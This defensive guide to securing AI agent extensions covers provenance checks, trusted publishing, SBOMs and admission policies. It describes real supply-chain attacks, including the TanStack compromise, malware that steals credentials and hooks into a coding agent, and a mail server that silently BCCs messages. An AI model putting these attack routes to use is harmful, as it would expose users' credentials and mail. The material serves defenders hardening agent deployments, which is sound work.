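Suppose an attacker copies the adapter's repository, adds a line that leaks mail and builds the result on GitHub. The signature, digest, format and builder would all pass their checks, and the release would first fail at step 6. A tool that reports only "provenance verified" may have stopped at step 5.

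SLSA's checks are meant to stop an attacker who can start a build and upload to the registry but can't write to the source repository. If the attacker can write to the repository, the company relies on the review in step 8 and on somebody reading the code.

A registry can run the same checks when the publisher uploads a package, which protects all its users at once, and an independent monitoring service can run them afterwards. The company should still run its own checks, because the registry's won't protect it if an attacker controls the registry. One central service can verify the release and give every host the approved digest, so the 2,000 agents don't each have to run the checks.

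### Publishing without a stored token

Provenance records how a package was built but doesn't control who may upload it. Traditionally, a maintainer logged in to the registry by hand or stored an upload token in the build service, and the token worked until someone cancelled it. Anyone who stole the token could publish a new version from anywhere.

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived identity from the build service:

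1. The maintainer registers a repository and workflow file with the registry as the package's trusted publisher.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service issues it the same kind of identity token that Sigstore uses, naming the repository and workflow. The standard behind these tokens is OpenID Connect (OIDC).
3. The registry checks the token against the registration and gives the workflow short-lived permission to publish.
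4. The workflow uploads the package, and the permission expires.

npm, PyPI and crates.io (the registry for the Rust language) all support it. After a series of attacks on npm, GitHub advised maintainers to adopt it, and the advice comes first among the three points that Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding The Github Recommendations For Npm Maintainers* (2026) explains.

The benefit is incomplete if a project still accepts uploads made with tokens. npm and crates.io let a project refuse them. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) estimates that this setting would have blocked 20 of 41 malicious releases from past attacks, all published with only a stolen token. It would not have blocked the other 21, because the attacker had taken over a maintainer's whole account and could have changed the setting.

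A package uploaded through a trusted publisher doesn't always come with an attestation. For these uploads, crates.io records the repository, workflow run and commit but doesn't provide a signed attestation. A customer who wants provenance has to check for it separately.

As with Sigstore, the workflow becomes the target for attackers, because any code running in it with permission to request an identity can publish packages.

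### The TanStack compromise of 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. According to OSV's public advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an attacker used the project's legitimate trusted publisher to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. The most popular of these packages, @tanstack/react-router, had more than 12 million downloads a week. The attacker didn't modify the publishing workflow and, according to TanStack, stole no npm tokens.

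The attack combined three known weaknesses. One of the project's workflows ran code that outsiders had proposed. That workflow and the release workflow shared a cache, which stores files to speed up later builds. Code running on the build machine could obtain the release workflow's identity token. The attacker used a proposed change to plant tampered files in the cache and waited for the next release run to load them.

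Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote the project's own account the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. In Coordinated Universal Time, the main events were:

- 11:29: The tampered files entered the shared cache. Two minutes later the attacker closed the proposal, having changed it so that it appeared to contain nothing.
- 19:15: A maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release workflow.
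- 19:20 to 19:26: Two release runs uploaded the 84 versions, two for each package.
- About 19:50: An outside researcher reported the attack publicly and told npm.
- About 20:00: The maintainers began to respond.
- About 21:00: They finished scanning all 295 TanStack packages, confirmed that 42 were affected and began to put warnings on the bad versions.
- 21:30: They identified the entry point and emptied the caches of all their repositories.

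Installing an affected version was enough to run the malware. It collected cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials, then looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) adds that the malware could hook itself into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it ran at every launch. The monitoring company Grafana Labs was among the victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

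The security firm StepSecurity established that the malicious packages had valid provenance. If a customer had run the nine-step check on one of them, the digest would have matched. The builder (GitHub), repository (TanStack/router), workflow file (release.yml) and branch (main) were the same as for a legitimate release. A reviewer who opened the commit would have found the maintainers' own harmless fix.

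The attestation was accurate, because that workflow in that repository did produce those files. But it did not show that the files contained only what the commit contained. The release run also used the cache, and the attacker's code in the cache changed the output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports StepSecurity's summary that provenance confirms which pipeline made a package but not "whether the pipeline was behaving as intended."

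StepSecurity also described the attestations as SLSA Build Level 3 (L3), and several news reports repeated this, but the setup doesn't seem to meet the definition of that level. L3 requires the build service to prevent runs from influencing one another, even within a project, and here one run altered another through the cache. L3 also requires that build steps can't reach the secrets used for signing, but the attacker's code obtained the identity token that a workflow uses to get its signing certificate. A customer that had listed this setup at L3 was trusting it too much.

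Two further checks could have exposed the packages. The first is to look up the run named in the provenance. Both release runs failed because the malware broke the project's tests, and the workflow skipped its own publishing step, so a customer who looked up the run would have seen that it failed. The postmortem acknowledges that this was luck. An attacker who left the tests intact would have gone unnoticed for longer. The second, more robust check is to rebuild the package from the named commit on a clean machine, without the shared cache, and compare the files. This could have revealed the large script in the malicious packages, which was not in the project's source. But many packages don't come out identical on a second build, so a person often has to sort harmless differences from suspicious ones.

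Publishers can do more than customers about this kind of attack. Linsley's main complaint about trusted publishing was that nobody reviews each upload once the link is set up. npm has since partly addressed this with staged publishing, where a maintainer approves a release with a second authentication factor before it becomes available. An adapter's publisher can also keep the release workflow from sharing a cache with any job that runs outsiders' code.

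The technique has spread beyond TanStack. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Mascellino reported another case in September in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026). Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through projects' own trusted publishers by late September. If that total includes all 84 of TanStack's, the TanStack attack accounts for most of it. The 119 versions are a small part of the 4,229 malicious versions in the same count, so provenance remains useful against the more common attacker, who has a stolen password or token but doesn't control the build.

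### Refusing a release with weaker evidence

An attacker with a stolen token usually uploads from their own machine, so the malicious release lacks the provenance that earlier releases had. In November 2025, the JavaScript package manager pnpm introduced an optional rule, no-downgrade, to catch this. The rule ranks releases with a trusted publisher above those with provenance alone, and those with provenance above those with no evidence. If a new release ranks below any earlier stable release of the same package, pnpm blocks the installation.

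Santos-Grueiro measured what the rule costs and what it catches, using several sets of data:

- To count blocked installs, he ran pnpm 10.29.3 on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 recently updated ones, on 27 September 2026.
- To test detection, he reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials. They produced 41 malicious releases of 15 packages, on npm and PyPI.
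- To see how often the rule could help at all, he took every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026, which gave 1,654 attacked packages with an established history.
- To study changes of signer, he collected the release histories of 1,181 packages from five registries.

The rule blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). In a second sample of recently updated packages, drawn a week later, it blocked 9.2%. In most cases, pnpm blocked a dependency rather than the package itself. All 92 failures in the original samples came from 34 releases, which makes the percentages unstable. For the popular packages, the 95% interval runs from zero to 4.5%.

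One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. semver is a small library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers released version 7.5.2 with provenance to fix a security flaw. The next month a maintainer released the same fix as 6.3.1 for people still on the 6.x series, but uploaded it by hand without provenance. pnpm orders releases by date, so it compares 6.3.1 with the earlier 7.x releases and blocks the security fix as a "possible package takeover". Of the 4,516 public GitHub repositories that Santos-Grueiro found using the rule, 994 had an exception for exactly this version.

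The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. These came from five of the 12 attacks, all on packages that had previously published provenance or similar evidence. The other seven attacks hit packages with no earlier evidence, so the rule had no loss of evidence to detect. This is probably the usual situation, since only 289 of the 1,654 attacked packages in the advisories (17.5%) had earlier evidence. That share is also uncertain, with an interval from 6.5% to 43.9%, because about half of the 289 packages come from two large campaigns.

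Attackers who knew about the rule could have avoided it for 15 of the 17 flagged releases. In 13 cases, the earlier releases had only provenance. pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not which repository it names, so an attacker could have built the malware in their own repository and attached valid provenance. In the other two cases, both versions of the HTTP library axios, the attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have registered a different trusted publisher. The count of 17 may be too high, because the registries had deleted the malicious releases and Santos-Grueiro had to infer that the releases in two of the five attacks had no provenance.

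Comparing a release only with earlier ones in its own series would let semver 6.3.1 through, but it would also pass axios 0.30.4, a malicious release that followed the maintainers' own hand-published 0.30.3. The two axios releases named the same account, and neither had provenance. In the registry's records, only an email address that the attacker had changed distinguished them.

Exempting old releases works better. pnpm has a setting that skips the check for any release older than a chosen age, and every release that blocked a popular package was more than 600 days old. With a 30-day limit, no popular package failed, and failures among recently updated packages fell from 77 to 19. The rule would still have checked 16 of the 17 malicious releases it flagged, because registries removed those 16 before they were 30 days old. In the larger set of advisories, 78% of the flagged versions had an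 advisory within 30 days, compared with 48% within seven. A 30-day limit therefore seems sensible for a company that finds the full rule too disruptive.

Later versions of pnpm added more ranks, with mixed results. They place staged publishing above an ordinary trusted publisher. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of version 12, seven recently updated packages that had installed under version 10 failed to install, five of them because an earlier release had been staged and a later one had not. A publisher that tries staged publishing once may therefore have to use it for every later release.

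An exception should name one exact version that somebody has reviewed, because a company that exempts all of axios to get 0.30.3 also admits 0.30.4. Publishers can make such exceptions unnecessary by releasing backports through their usual workflow. The maintainers of uuid, a library that generates identifiers, published the security fix 13.0.1 by hand, and pnpm rejected it. They released the fix again as 13.0.2 through their trusted publisher, and pnpm accepted it.

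### Which identity fields to pin

The rule in pnpm does not check whose provenance it finds. A company can close this gap by pinning the signer: storing the expected identity and raising an alert when a new release has a different one. The company has to decide how much of the identity to store, because a Sigstore certificate combines the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag in one string, such as nodejs/undici/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main for the HTTP client undici.

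Santos-Grueiro tested four choices on 165 npm and PyPI packages that had at least two releases signed this way. The table shows the share of packages that would have triggered at least one alert between April 2024 and September 2026 if each release had been compared with the one before it.

| Identity compared | All 165 packages | npm (79) | PyPI (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, workflow file and exact branch or tag | 75.8% | 67.1% | 83.7% |
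| The same, but accepting any tag | 30.3% | 48.1% | 14.0% |
| Repository and workflow file | 13.9% | 20.3% | 8.1% |
| Repository of the workflow only | 7.9% | 10.1% | 5.8% |

Most alerts are useless under the strictest choice, which includes the branch or tag in the comparison. If a project signs from release tags, one certificate contains the tag v2.4.0 and the next contains v2.4.1, so every legitimate update looks like it has a new signer. If a company had 50 extensions that behaved like this sample, about 38 would have set off at least one alert, compared with about seven if it ignored the branch or tag. People who see so many false alarms will probably also approve the update when an alarm is real.

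But ignoring the branch or tag completely loses useful information. Of 23 packages signed from several branches, 15 used branches named after a maintained release series, and a release from any other branch would be a reason to look more closely. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends pinning the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and still checking the branch for projects that release from maintenance branches.

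Some projects build with a shared workflow from another repository, and the signer's name in the certificate is then that of the shared workflow. Any other project that uses the same workflow, including an attacker's, gets the same signer name. The certificate records the source repository in a separate field, and a company should pin that as well. This adds little work, because the source repository changed in only 12 of the 165 packages.

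For the email adapter, this gives the following settings:

| Field | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Exact | It rarely changes, and the trust in everything else depends on it |
| Source repository | Exact owner and name | Catches valid provenance from an attacker's repository |
| Workflow file, and its repository if shared | Exact | Keeps out less protected workflows |
| Tag | Must match the version number, as v2.4.1 does for 2.4.1 | Changes with every release, but predictably |
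| Branch | Exact, only if the project releases from branches | Otherwise produces needless alerts |
| Commit, digest and run number | Record, then pin the digest after approval | New for every release |

Requiring the tag to match the version number is slightly stricter than accepting any tag, but it causes no extra alerts if the publisher names its tags consistently. The company can see whether it does from earlier releases.

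Pins need a separate rule for releases with no attestation. None of the 41 reconstructed malicious releases carried a Sigstore signature, so a pin that only compares signers would have had nothing to compare and raised no alert. The study therefore measures how many false alarms a pin causes but gives no direct evidence of how many attacks it stops. Together with a rule that rejects missing provenance, a pinned source repository should close the route that was open in 13 of the 15 avoidable cases. It should also catch a newly registered trusted publisher, as long as the company stores the expected values itself instead of reading them from the registry account the attacker controls.

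Legitimate changes will trigger some alerts. For example, the project wasm-bindgen moved its repository to a new owner, and the scientific library scikit-learn switched to a separate repository for releases. If the adapter's publisher makes a similar change, the company should confirm it through a channel it already trusts, such as the publisher's main website or a known contact, before changing the stored value.

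## Listing what is inside: software bills of materials for extensions

The provenance of adapter 2.4.1 covers the adapter's own source and build, but much of the code that runs with it comes from other authors' libraries. A new release of any of these libraries could contain malicious code, as releases of 42 TanStack packages did in May 2026. When that happens, the company needs to know quickly whether it has the library anywhere. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a release, including the libraries that its libraries use.

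### The minimum contents

The main reference is the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner agencies, most of them outside the United States. It replaces a 2021 version and has 17 data fields, ten of them new.

Eight fields describe each component. The table shows them for the adapter and two libraries, all invented. The adapter uses examplemime to assemble messages, and examplemime uses examplefold to split long header lines.

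| Field | Adapter | Its library | The library's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | email-adapter | examplemime | examplefold |
| Version | 2.4.1 | 3.0.2 | 1.3.1 |
| Producer | examplemail | Examplemime project | Unknown |
| Identifier | pkg:npm/email-adapter@2.4.1 | pkg:npm/examplemime@3.0.2 | pkg:npm/examplefold@1.3.1 |
| Digest | 7c1e… | b04a… | e92f… |
| Digest algorithm | SHA-256 | SHA-256 | SHA-256 |
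| Licence | Proprietary | MIT | MIT |
| Depends on | examplemime | examplefold | Nothing |

Each component's identifier combines its registry, name and version in a standard form, so that a program can look it up in a vulnerability database. The list's author may enter "unknown" as a value, but must distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding.

The other nine fields describe the list itself: its author, the author's signature, a timestamp, the list's version, the name and version of its format, the name and version of the tool that generated it, and the stage at which the tool ran.

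The 2021 minimum required only top-level dependencies, so a list could meet it without mentioning examplefold. The new minimum requires every component at every depth, and a new list with each release. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't in the list.

Two formats are widely used. SPDX is an ISO standard, and CycloneDX comes from the software security foundation OWASP. Microsoft's *Tutorial 26 — SBOM Generation and Artifact Signing*, part of a toolkit for governing agents, recommends SPDX for licence compliance and CycloneDX for tracking vulnerabilities. Either format can hold the entry above. CISA tells organisations to accept any widely used format, so a company with many suppliers needs a tool that reads both.

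### Generating the list and tying it to a release

A publisher can generate an SBOM at three stages:

- Before the build, a tool reads the source repository, mainly the files in which developers declare their libraries. This is easy, but the list may include test tools that never ship and miss anything that the build adds.
- During the build, the build system records what it fetches and uses. This can be the most accurate method, but only the publisher can do it.
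- After the build, a tool opens the finished package and looks for components it recognises. A customer can do this without the publisher's help.

According to *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026), most SBOMs come from the third method, and the tools rely heavily on package metadata.

Packages from npm and PyPI complicate this because they usually don't contain their libraries. They name a range of acceptable versions for each library, and the installer normally picks the newest one that fits. Two agents that install adapter 2.4.1 a week apart can end up with different versions of examplefold, and no single list from the publisher can be right for both. An MCP bundle avoids the problem by including its dependencies. Otherwise, the company can install the adapter once, generate the list from the result and distribute that copy to all 2,000 agents.

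An SBOM in a separate file could belong to any version of the package. To tie it to one version, the publisher puts it in a signed attestation like the one for provenance, with the package's digest as the subject and the SBOM as the predicate. GitHub offers a build step that creates this attestation, and the customer checks it with GitHub's command-line tool.

The signature doesn't make the list accurate. In Microsoft's tutorial, the generator scans the repository, but the example attestation attaches the list to the finished Python package. If the build added a library, the list would omit it and the attestation would still verify. CISA doesn't include accuracy in its minimum, but it suggests using analysis tools to look for unlisted components. The company can run its own generator on the package and ask the publisher about any differences.

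### Finding the agents that run a malicious library

Suppose a security firm reports that examplefold 1.3.1 is malicious. The company then takes four steps:

1. Search the SBOMs of all its extensions, at every depth, for pkg:npm/examplefold@1.3.1.
2. Note the digest of every release whose list contains it.
3. Look up those digests in the inventory of which agent runs which release.
4. Combine the results and count each agent once.

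Suppose the search finds two releases: adapter 2.4.1, which 60 agents run, and a calendar server, which 300 agents run. If 15 agents run both, then 60 + 300 − 15 = 345 agents run at least one of them. Searching only the adapter would have missed 285 of these agents.

A company can tell from the SBOMs which releases are bad, but it needs an inventory by digest to find where they are installed. The inventory should also record past installations, because malware that runs during installation, as the TanStack malware did, may have stolen credentials from an agent that has since moved to a clean version. The company should treat an extension without an SBOM as unknown rather than safe.

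### Statements that a vulnerability doesn't apply

The same search works for libraries with ordinary security flaws, but it returns far too many results. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in a product's listed components can't be exploited in that product. The figure is rough, but it helps explain why many customers never ask for SBOMs.

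In a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, the publisher gives the status of one release with respect to one vulnerability. The status can be "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation", and "not affected" should come with a reason.

Suppose examplemime has a flaw in the code that reads attachments, and adapter 2.4.1 uses the library only to write messages. The publisher can state that 2.4.1 is not affected because the vulnerable code never runs. If version 2.5.0 adds a tool that opens attachments, the statement doesn't hold for that version, so the company should apply it only to the release it names.

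A publisher can write such statements in OpenVEX, CycloneDX or the Common Security Advisory Framework, which became an ISO standard in 2025. Tools still handle them inconsistently. A study by Churakova and Ekstedt, cited by Reddypalle and colleagues, found little agreement among container scanners that support VEX.

A statement's reliability also depends on the publisher's judgement, and publishers have a commercial reason to prefer "not affected". The company should ignore the argument that a malicious library's code never runs, since malware can run at installation even if the adapter never calls it.

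### Undeclared files in extension marketplaces

Reddypalle and colleagues measured how much of the content of software extensions is undeclared. Their tool, Darkfiles, lists the files in a package and subtracts those that the package's metadata accounts for. They applied it to several kinds of software, including two extension marketplaces. One distributes plugins for Jenkins, a server that builds and releases software, and the other, Open VSX, distributes extensions for code editors. The results may not apply to agent extensions, which neither marketplace specializes in, but both offer third-party code that runs inside a host with the user's or server's access.

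The researchers collected all 2,066 Jenkins plugins and searched them for JAR files, the usual packaging for Java libraries. Across the 1,102 plugins for which they calculated a share, an average of 10% of a plugin's libraries were undeclared. The median was zero, so a minority of plugins accounts for the problem, with 318 plugins containing 1,737 undeclared JARs. Another 57 plugins contained a different version of a library from the one they declared. This is worse than an omission, because the list can show a safe version while the package contains a vulnerable one.

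They then checked the libraries against 20 families that attackers often exploit and found 648 vulnerable copies in 381 plugins, which together had about 200,000 installations. For 54.6% of these copies, the plugin's metadata either omitted the library or listed a safe version.

The Open VSX analysis started from about 3,000 of the most-downloaded extensions and covered 1,249. Fewer than 2% used the npm field for declaring bundled libraries. The analysis could identify undeclared packages in 187 extensions, and 1,259 of those packages matched known vulnerabilities, 132 of them critical. One popular extension declared 14 packages and contained 88 more. Some extensions also included .env files, SSH folders and the session data of AI assistants. A careless publisher could likewise include .env files in an MCP bundle.

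The Open VSX figures are a minimum because most of the extensions had gone through a JavaScript bundler, which merges all the libraries into one compressed file and removes their names and versions. Neither Darkfiles nor an ordinary SBOM generator can reliably separate the libraries again. Many MCP servers are also JavaScript programs. If a publisher bundles one this way, only an SBOM made before or during the build will name its libraries.

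The study may overstate the gap in another respect. It compared packages with their declared dependencies rather than with the output of SBOM generators, and a generator that opens the finished package could find some undeclared libraries. A match with a known vulnerability also doesn't mean that an attacker can exploit that vulnerability in the extension.

Generators and scanners also disagree widely. Reddypalle and colleagues cite an experiment in which Imtiaz and colleagues ran nine tools on the same application and got anywhere from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies. Part of that range comes from the tools' different vulnerability databases, so it overstates the disagreement about which components are present. In another study they cite, Kawaguchi and colleagues examined more than 3,500 container images. About half contained software installed by hand, and prominent SBOM tools missed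 30% to 70% of those installations. A company should therefore use the same version of the same generator when it compares 2.4.0 with 2.4.1. Otherwise it may mistake a difference between tools for a change in the adapter.

### What an ordinary SBOM omits for agents

Even a perfect SBOM would not have exposed postmark-mcp. The BCC line was in the server's own code, so apart from the version number and digest, the list of components for 1.0.16 could have been identical to that for 1.0.15. Much of what determines an agent's behaviour is also not a component in the usual sense:

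- Tool definitions. The server may generate them as it runs, so a tool that scans files won't find them.
- Prompts and written instructions. CISA lets an SBOM leave out non-code files, and SKILL.md is one. A skill that consists only of instructions could have a valid SBOM with little more in it than the skill's name.
- Permissions. The list is the same whether the adapter may only read mail or may also send and delete it.
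- Remote endpoints, the addresses to which an extension sends data.
- Models. If the adapter has an outside model summarise long messages, the operator can change the model without a new release.
- Content that the extension fetches at run time, such as instructions on a web page.

CycloneDX has fields for services and models. A publisher can fill in some of this information by hand, but a generator that reads package metadata can't, because the metadata doesn't contain it. CISA acknowledges that AI systems and cloud services may need extra elements but doesn't define them.

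The G7 countries' cybersecurity working group published initial guidance on SBOMs for AI on 12 May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* (2026) lists its seven groups of fields, which cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, performance, infrastructure and security. None is mandatory. Allan Friedman, who used to lead CISA's work on SBOMs, liked many of the groups but said many were hard to measure or even define. The groups suit a company's whole agent system better than an email adapter, which may contain no model or dataset.

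### Three lists designed for agents

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes a Semantic MCP-BOM, which adds each tool's full description and input format to the component's identity and marks risky inputs, such as a recipient's address. It also records whether the tool reads protected data or sends data out, and whether the server checks inputs and keeps logs. For the email adapter, it would mark the reading tool as a source and the sending tool as an outlet, so a reviewer could see that private mail might flow from one to the other. A company could compare the lists for versions 2.4.0 and 2.4.1 to see whether a description had changed.

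Hao and Tan tested the list on six servers of their own, a flawed and a corrected version for each of three tasks. The checker looked for four kinds of flaw on each server, such as a recipient field that accepts any address, for a total of 24 checks. It found all 12 real flaws but also raised false alarms in nine of the 12 checks where there was no flaw. Flagging everything would have been only slightly worse, with the same 12 flaws found and 12 false alarms. A plain component list revealed none of the flaws because it has no fields for them.

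They also calculate a risk score from the list:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure is a weighted count of a server's sensitive functions, and control coverage is the share of that exposure that safeguards cover. The email server had an exposure of 14, and the corrections raised its coverage from 0.25 to 0.70, so its score fell from 10.5 to 4.2. Hao and Tan set the weights by hand, and the score didn't reliably predict the outcome of real attacks. The document server's score fell from 15.75 to 5.40, but the success rate of attacks on it rose from 8.3% to 25%. The score may help a reviewer notice missing safeguards, but a company shouldn't rely on it to admit an extension.

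*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an Agent Bill of Materials that covers the whole agent. The bill lists the model, a digest of the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), the connected tools and MCP servers, and ordinary software packages. The sample entry for an MCP server has a name, version, digest, permissions, manifest signature and last audit date. Chu calls the bill a concept, though a file format and validator exist, with 12 unit tests. The tests can show that the validator works, but not that the list helps anyone catch an attack.

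Chu's claim that attacks like postmark-mcp are undetectable without such a list seems too strong. An entry for version 1.0.16 would have had a new digest, as every release does, and probably the same permissions as before. The only useful hint would have been an audit date earlier than the release.

NVIDIA's staff complete a skill card, meant for human readers, before signing a skill. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* gives a template covering the skill's purpose, owner, licence, intended users, region, risks, output and version, with links to the scan report and signature. NVIDIA wants risks stated concretely. It considers "The skill uses APIs" too weak, and prefers a statement that the skill sends package names to a particular website and should never send source code or secrets. A reviewer can check a claim like that against the skill's network traffic. But the card is the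 skill author's own account, and NVIDIA considers it complete when a reviewer can understand the skill without first opening the source code, so a dishonest author could easily write a reassuring card.

| | Semantic MCP-BOM | Agent Bill of Materials | NVIDIA skill card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One MCP server | A whole agent | One skill |
| Libraries | Identity of the server only | Yes | No |
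| Tool definitions | Full text | Digest of the tool or its manifest | No |
| Prompts | No | Digest and origin of the system prompt | No |
| Permissions | Risky inputs and safeguards | Scope of each tool | In prose, as risks |
| Remote endpoints | Trust boundaries | Connected MCP servers | In prose, if the author mentions them |
| Models | No | Yes | Links to model cards |
| Run-time content | Optional record of actual tool calls | Digest of the agent's initial memory | No |
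| Tests | Six servers built for the study | Unit tests of the file format only | None reported |

None of the three is ready to replace an ordinary SBOM. For the email adapter, the company could keep a CycloneDX list of the libraries and add a short file of its own listing the approved tool definitions, the mail account's permissions and the network addresses the adapter may contact. It can check the tool definitions and network addresses automatically by comparing them with what the running adapter does.

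### What the law requires

CISA's document creates no new requirements. It describes what organisations should ask for and recommends that they put it in their contracts.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software, to draw up an SBOM as part of their technical documentation. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The main obligations, including the SBOM, apply from 11 December 2027.

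Whether the Act covers an extension depends on how the publisher supplies it. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the Act applies to commercial products on the EU market, whatever the manufacturer's size or location. A paid email adapter that runs on the customer's machines would normally be covered. Open-source software that nobody monetises is not covered, which excludes many free MCP servers and skills. Software that people only use remotely through a browser isn't a product in its own right. The position of a remote MCP server is less clear because it isn't used through a browser, but it can count as part of a product if the product's manufacturer runs it and the product needs it to work.

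The Act's minimum is also lower than CISA's. The Act requires the list to cover at least the top-level dependencies, so examplefold could be missing, and the manufacturer can decide whether to give the list to customers. A company that wants a complete list for adapter 2.4.1 should therefore ask for a contract that requires every component at every depth to be listed, a new list with each release, and an attestation that ties the list to the digest. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published practical guidance on 22 October 2026, aimed especially at small companies and open-source organisations. ENISA's advisory includes a threat model for SBOMs themselves.

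## Deciding whether to admit a release

The company now has a signer, a build record and a component list for adapter 2.4.1, and must use them to decide whether to admit it. An admission policy is a set of rules for whether agents may install a release and what the release may do. It works best at a single gate, such as an internal catalogue that is the 2,000 hosts' only source of extensions. Without such a gate, each user decides alone and with less information.

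A failed check can lead to one of three outcomes. If the evidence shows something is wrong, the company refuses the release. If evidence is missing or has changed, it holds the release until somebody finds out why. If the facts are clear but someone has to judge whether the benefit is worth the risk, it asks a named person to decide.

### Six checks in order

| Check | Refuse if | Hold if | Ask if |
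|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publisher | The signature or digest doesn't match | The signer has changed, or a publisher that used to sign has stopped | The publisher has never signed its releases |
| 2. Provenance | The attestation belongs to another file, or the builder isn't on the company's list | The repository or workflow has changed, or 2.4.0 had an attestation and 2.4.1 has none | The publisher has never provided provenance |
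| 3. SBOM | A component is known malware | The list is missing, or differs from the one the company generated | A component has a vulnerability that attackers might be able to exploit |
| 4. Scan | A person confirms that a finding is malicious | The scanner flags something or doesn't finish | The finding is real but has a plausible purpose |
| 5. Permissions | The release wants more than the company allows any extension of its kind | Its behaviour doesn't match the permissions it declares | It wants more than the previous release had |
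| 6. Human approval | The approver says no | Nobody has answered | Not applicable |

The quick automatic checks come first because the later ones depend on them. An SBOM from an unknown signer is unverified, and manually reviewing code from the wrong repository wastes the reviewer's time.

The policy requires approval for releases from publishers that have never signed, instead of refusing them, because many MCP servers and skills have neither a signature nor provenance. A company that refused them all would have few extensions left, and its staff would probably install the refused ones outside the gate. Each exception should cover a single digest, for the reason the axios releases showed.

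The approver needs a short summary of what changed since 2.4.0, including the code, libraries, tool definitions and permissions. According to NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, reviewers should be able to say whether a skill's description matches what its programs do, whether the skill declares its use of the network, the shell, files, environment variables and MCP, and whether its purpose justifies each one. If any of this is unclear, NVIDIA considers the skill not ready for broad deployment.

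A release should never be admitted without explicit approval. Urgent security fixes need to be admitted faster, so they can have a shorter wait after publication and go to the front of the queue. They should still go through the first two checks, which take seconds, because an attacker can also describe a release as an urgent fix.

### The lockfile

Approving a release does little good if hosts can later install something else under the same name. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers cloned existing skills and added code that stole credentials later. The security company Zenity Labs, which found the campaign, reported 1.7 million downloads for one family of these skills.

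A lockfile lists every approved release with its digest, and the installer refuses anything that doesn't match. Package managers such as npm already use lockfiles for a program's libraries. The entry for the email adapter might look like this:

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Release | email-adapter 2.4.1 | An automatic update to 2.4.2 |
| Package digest | 7c1e… | A different file under the same version number |
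| Libraries | examplemime 3.0.2 (b04a…), examplefold 1.3.1 (e92f…) | A newer library that nobody has reviewed |
| Tool definitions | 51d9… | A changed description reaching the model |
| Permissions | Read and send mail, contact the mail provider | An update that quietly gains access |
| Approval | Name, date and reason | An exception that nobody can explain later |

The host should check the package digest at every load and the tool definitions at every connection. For a remote server, the entry can contain only the address and the tool definitions.

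Anyone who can edit the lockfile can admit a release. The company should therefore keep the lockfile under version control, require a second person to approve each change, and sign it so that hosts can detect a forged copy. The reviewer then sees an update as a few changed lines next to the old ones.

A lockfile also keeps known flaws in place until somebody approves a newer entry, so the company should check the locked releases against vulnerability databases every day.

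### Updates that ask for new permissions

Suppose version 2.4.0 of an extension can read and send mail, and version 2.4.1 also requests access to the address book. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for this case, as part of a design for security teams at financial companies. Each extension has a signed manifest that lists the tools, data sources and kinds of model it needs. The system refuses any extension that is unsigned or requests more than the operator's registered limits allow. If a new version stays within those limits but requests more than the previous one, staff can install it but can't enable it until somebody approves the change with a written justification, which the system logs. Fatouros and colleagues haven't yet tested the design.

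Separating installation from enabling lets the company copy 2.4.1 to all 2,000 machines and check the digests there while 2.4.0 keeps working. The approver only has to decide about the address book, and enabling the release afterwards takes seconds. If 2.4.1 also contains a security fix, the company can enable it immediately with the old permissions, provided the host itself can block access to the address book.

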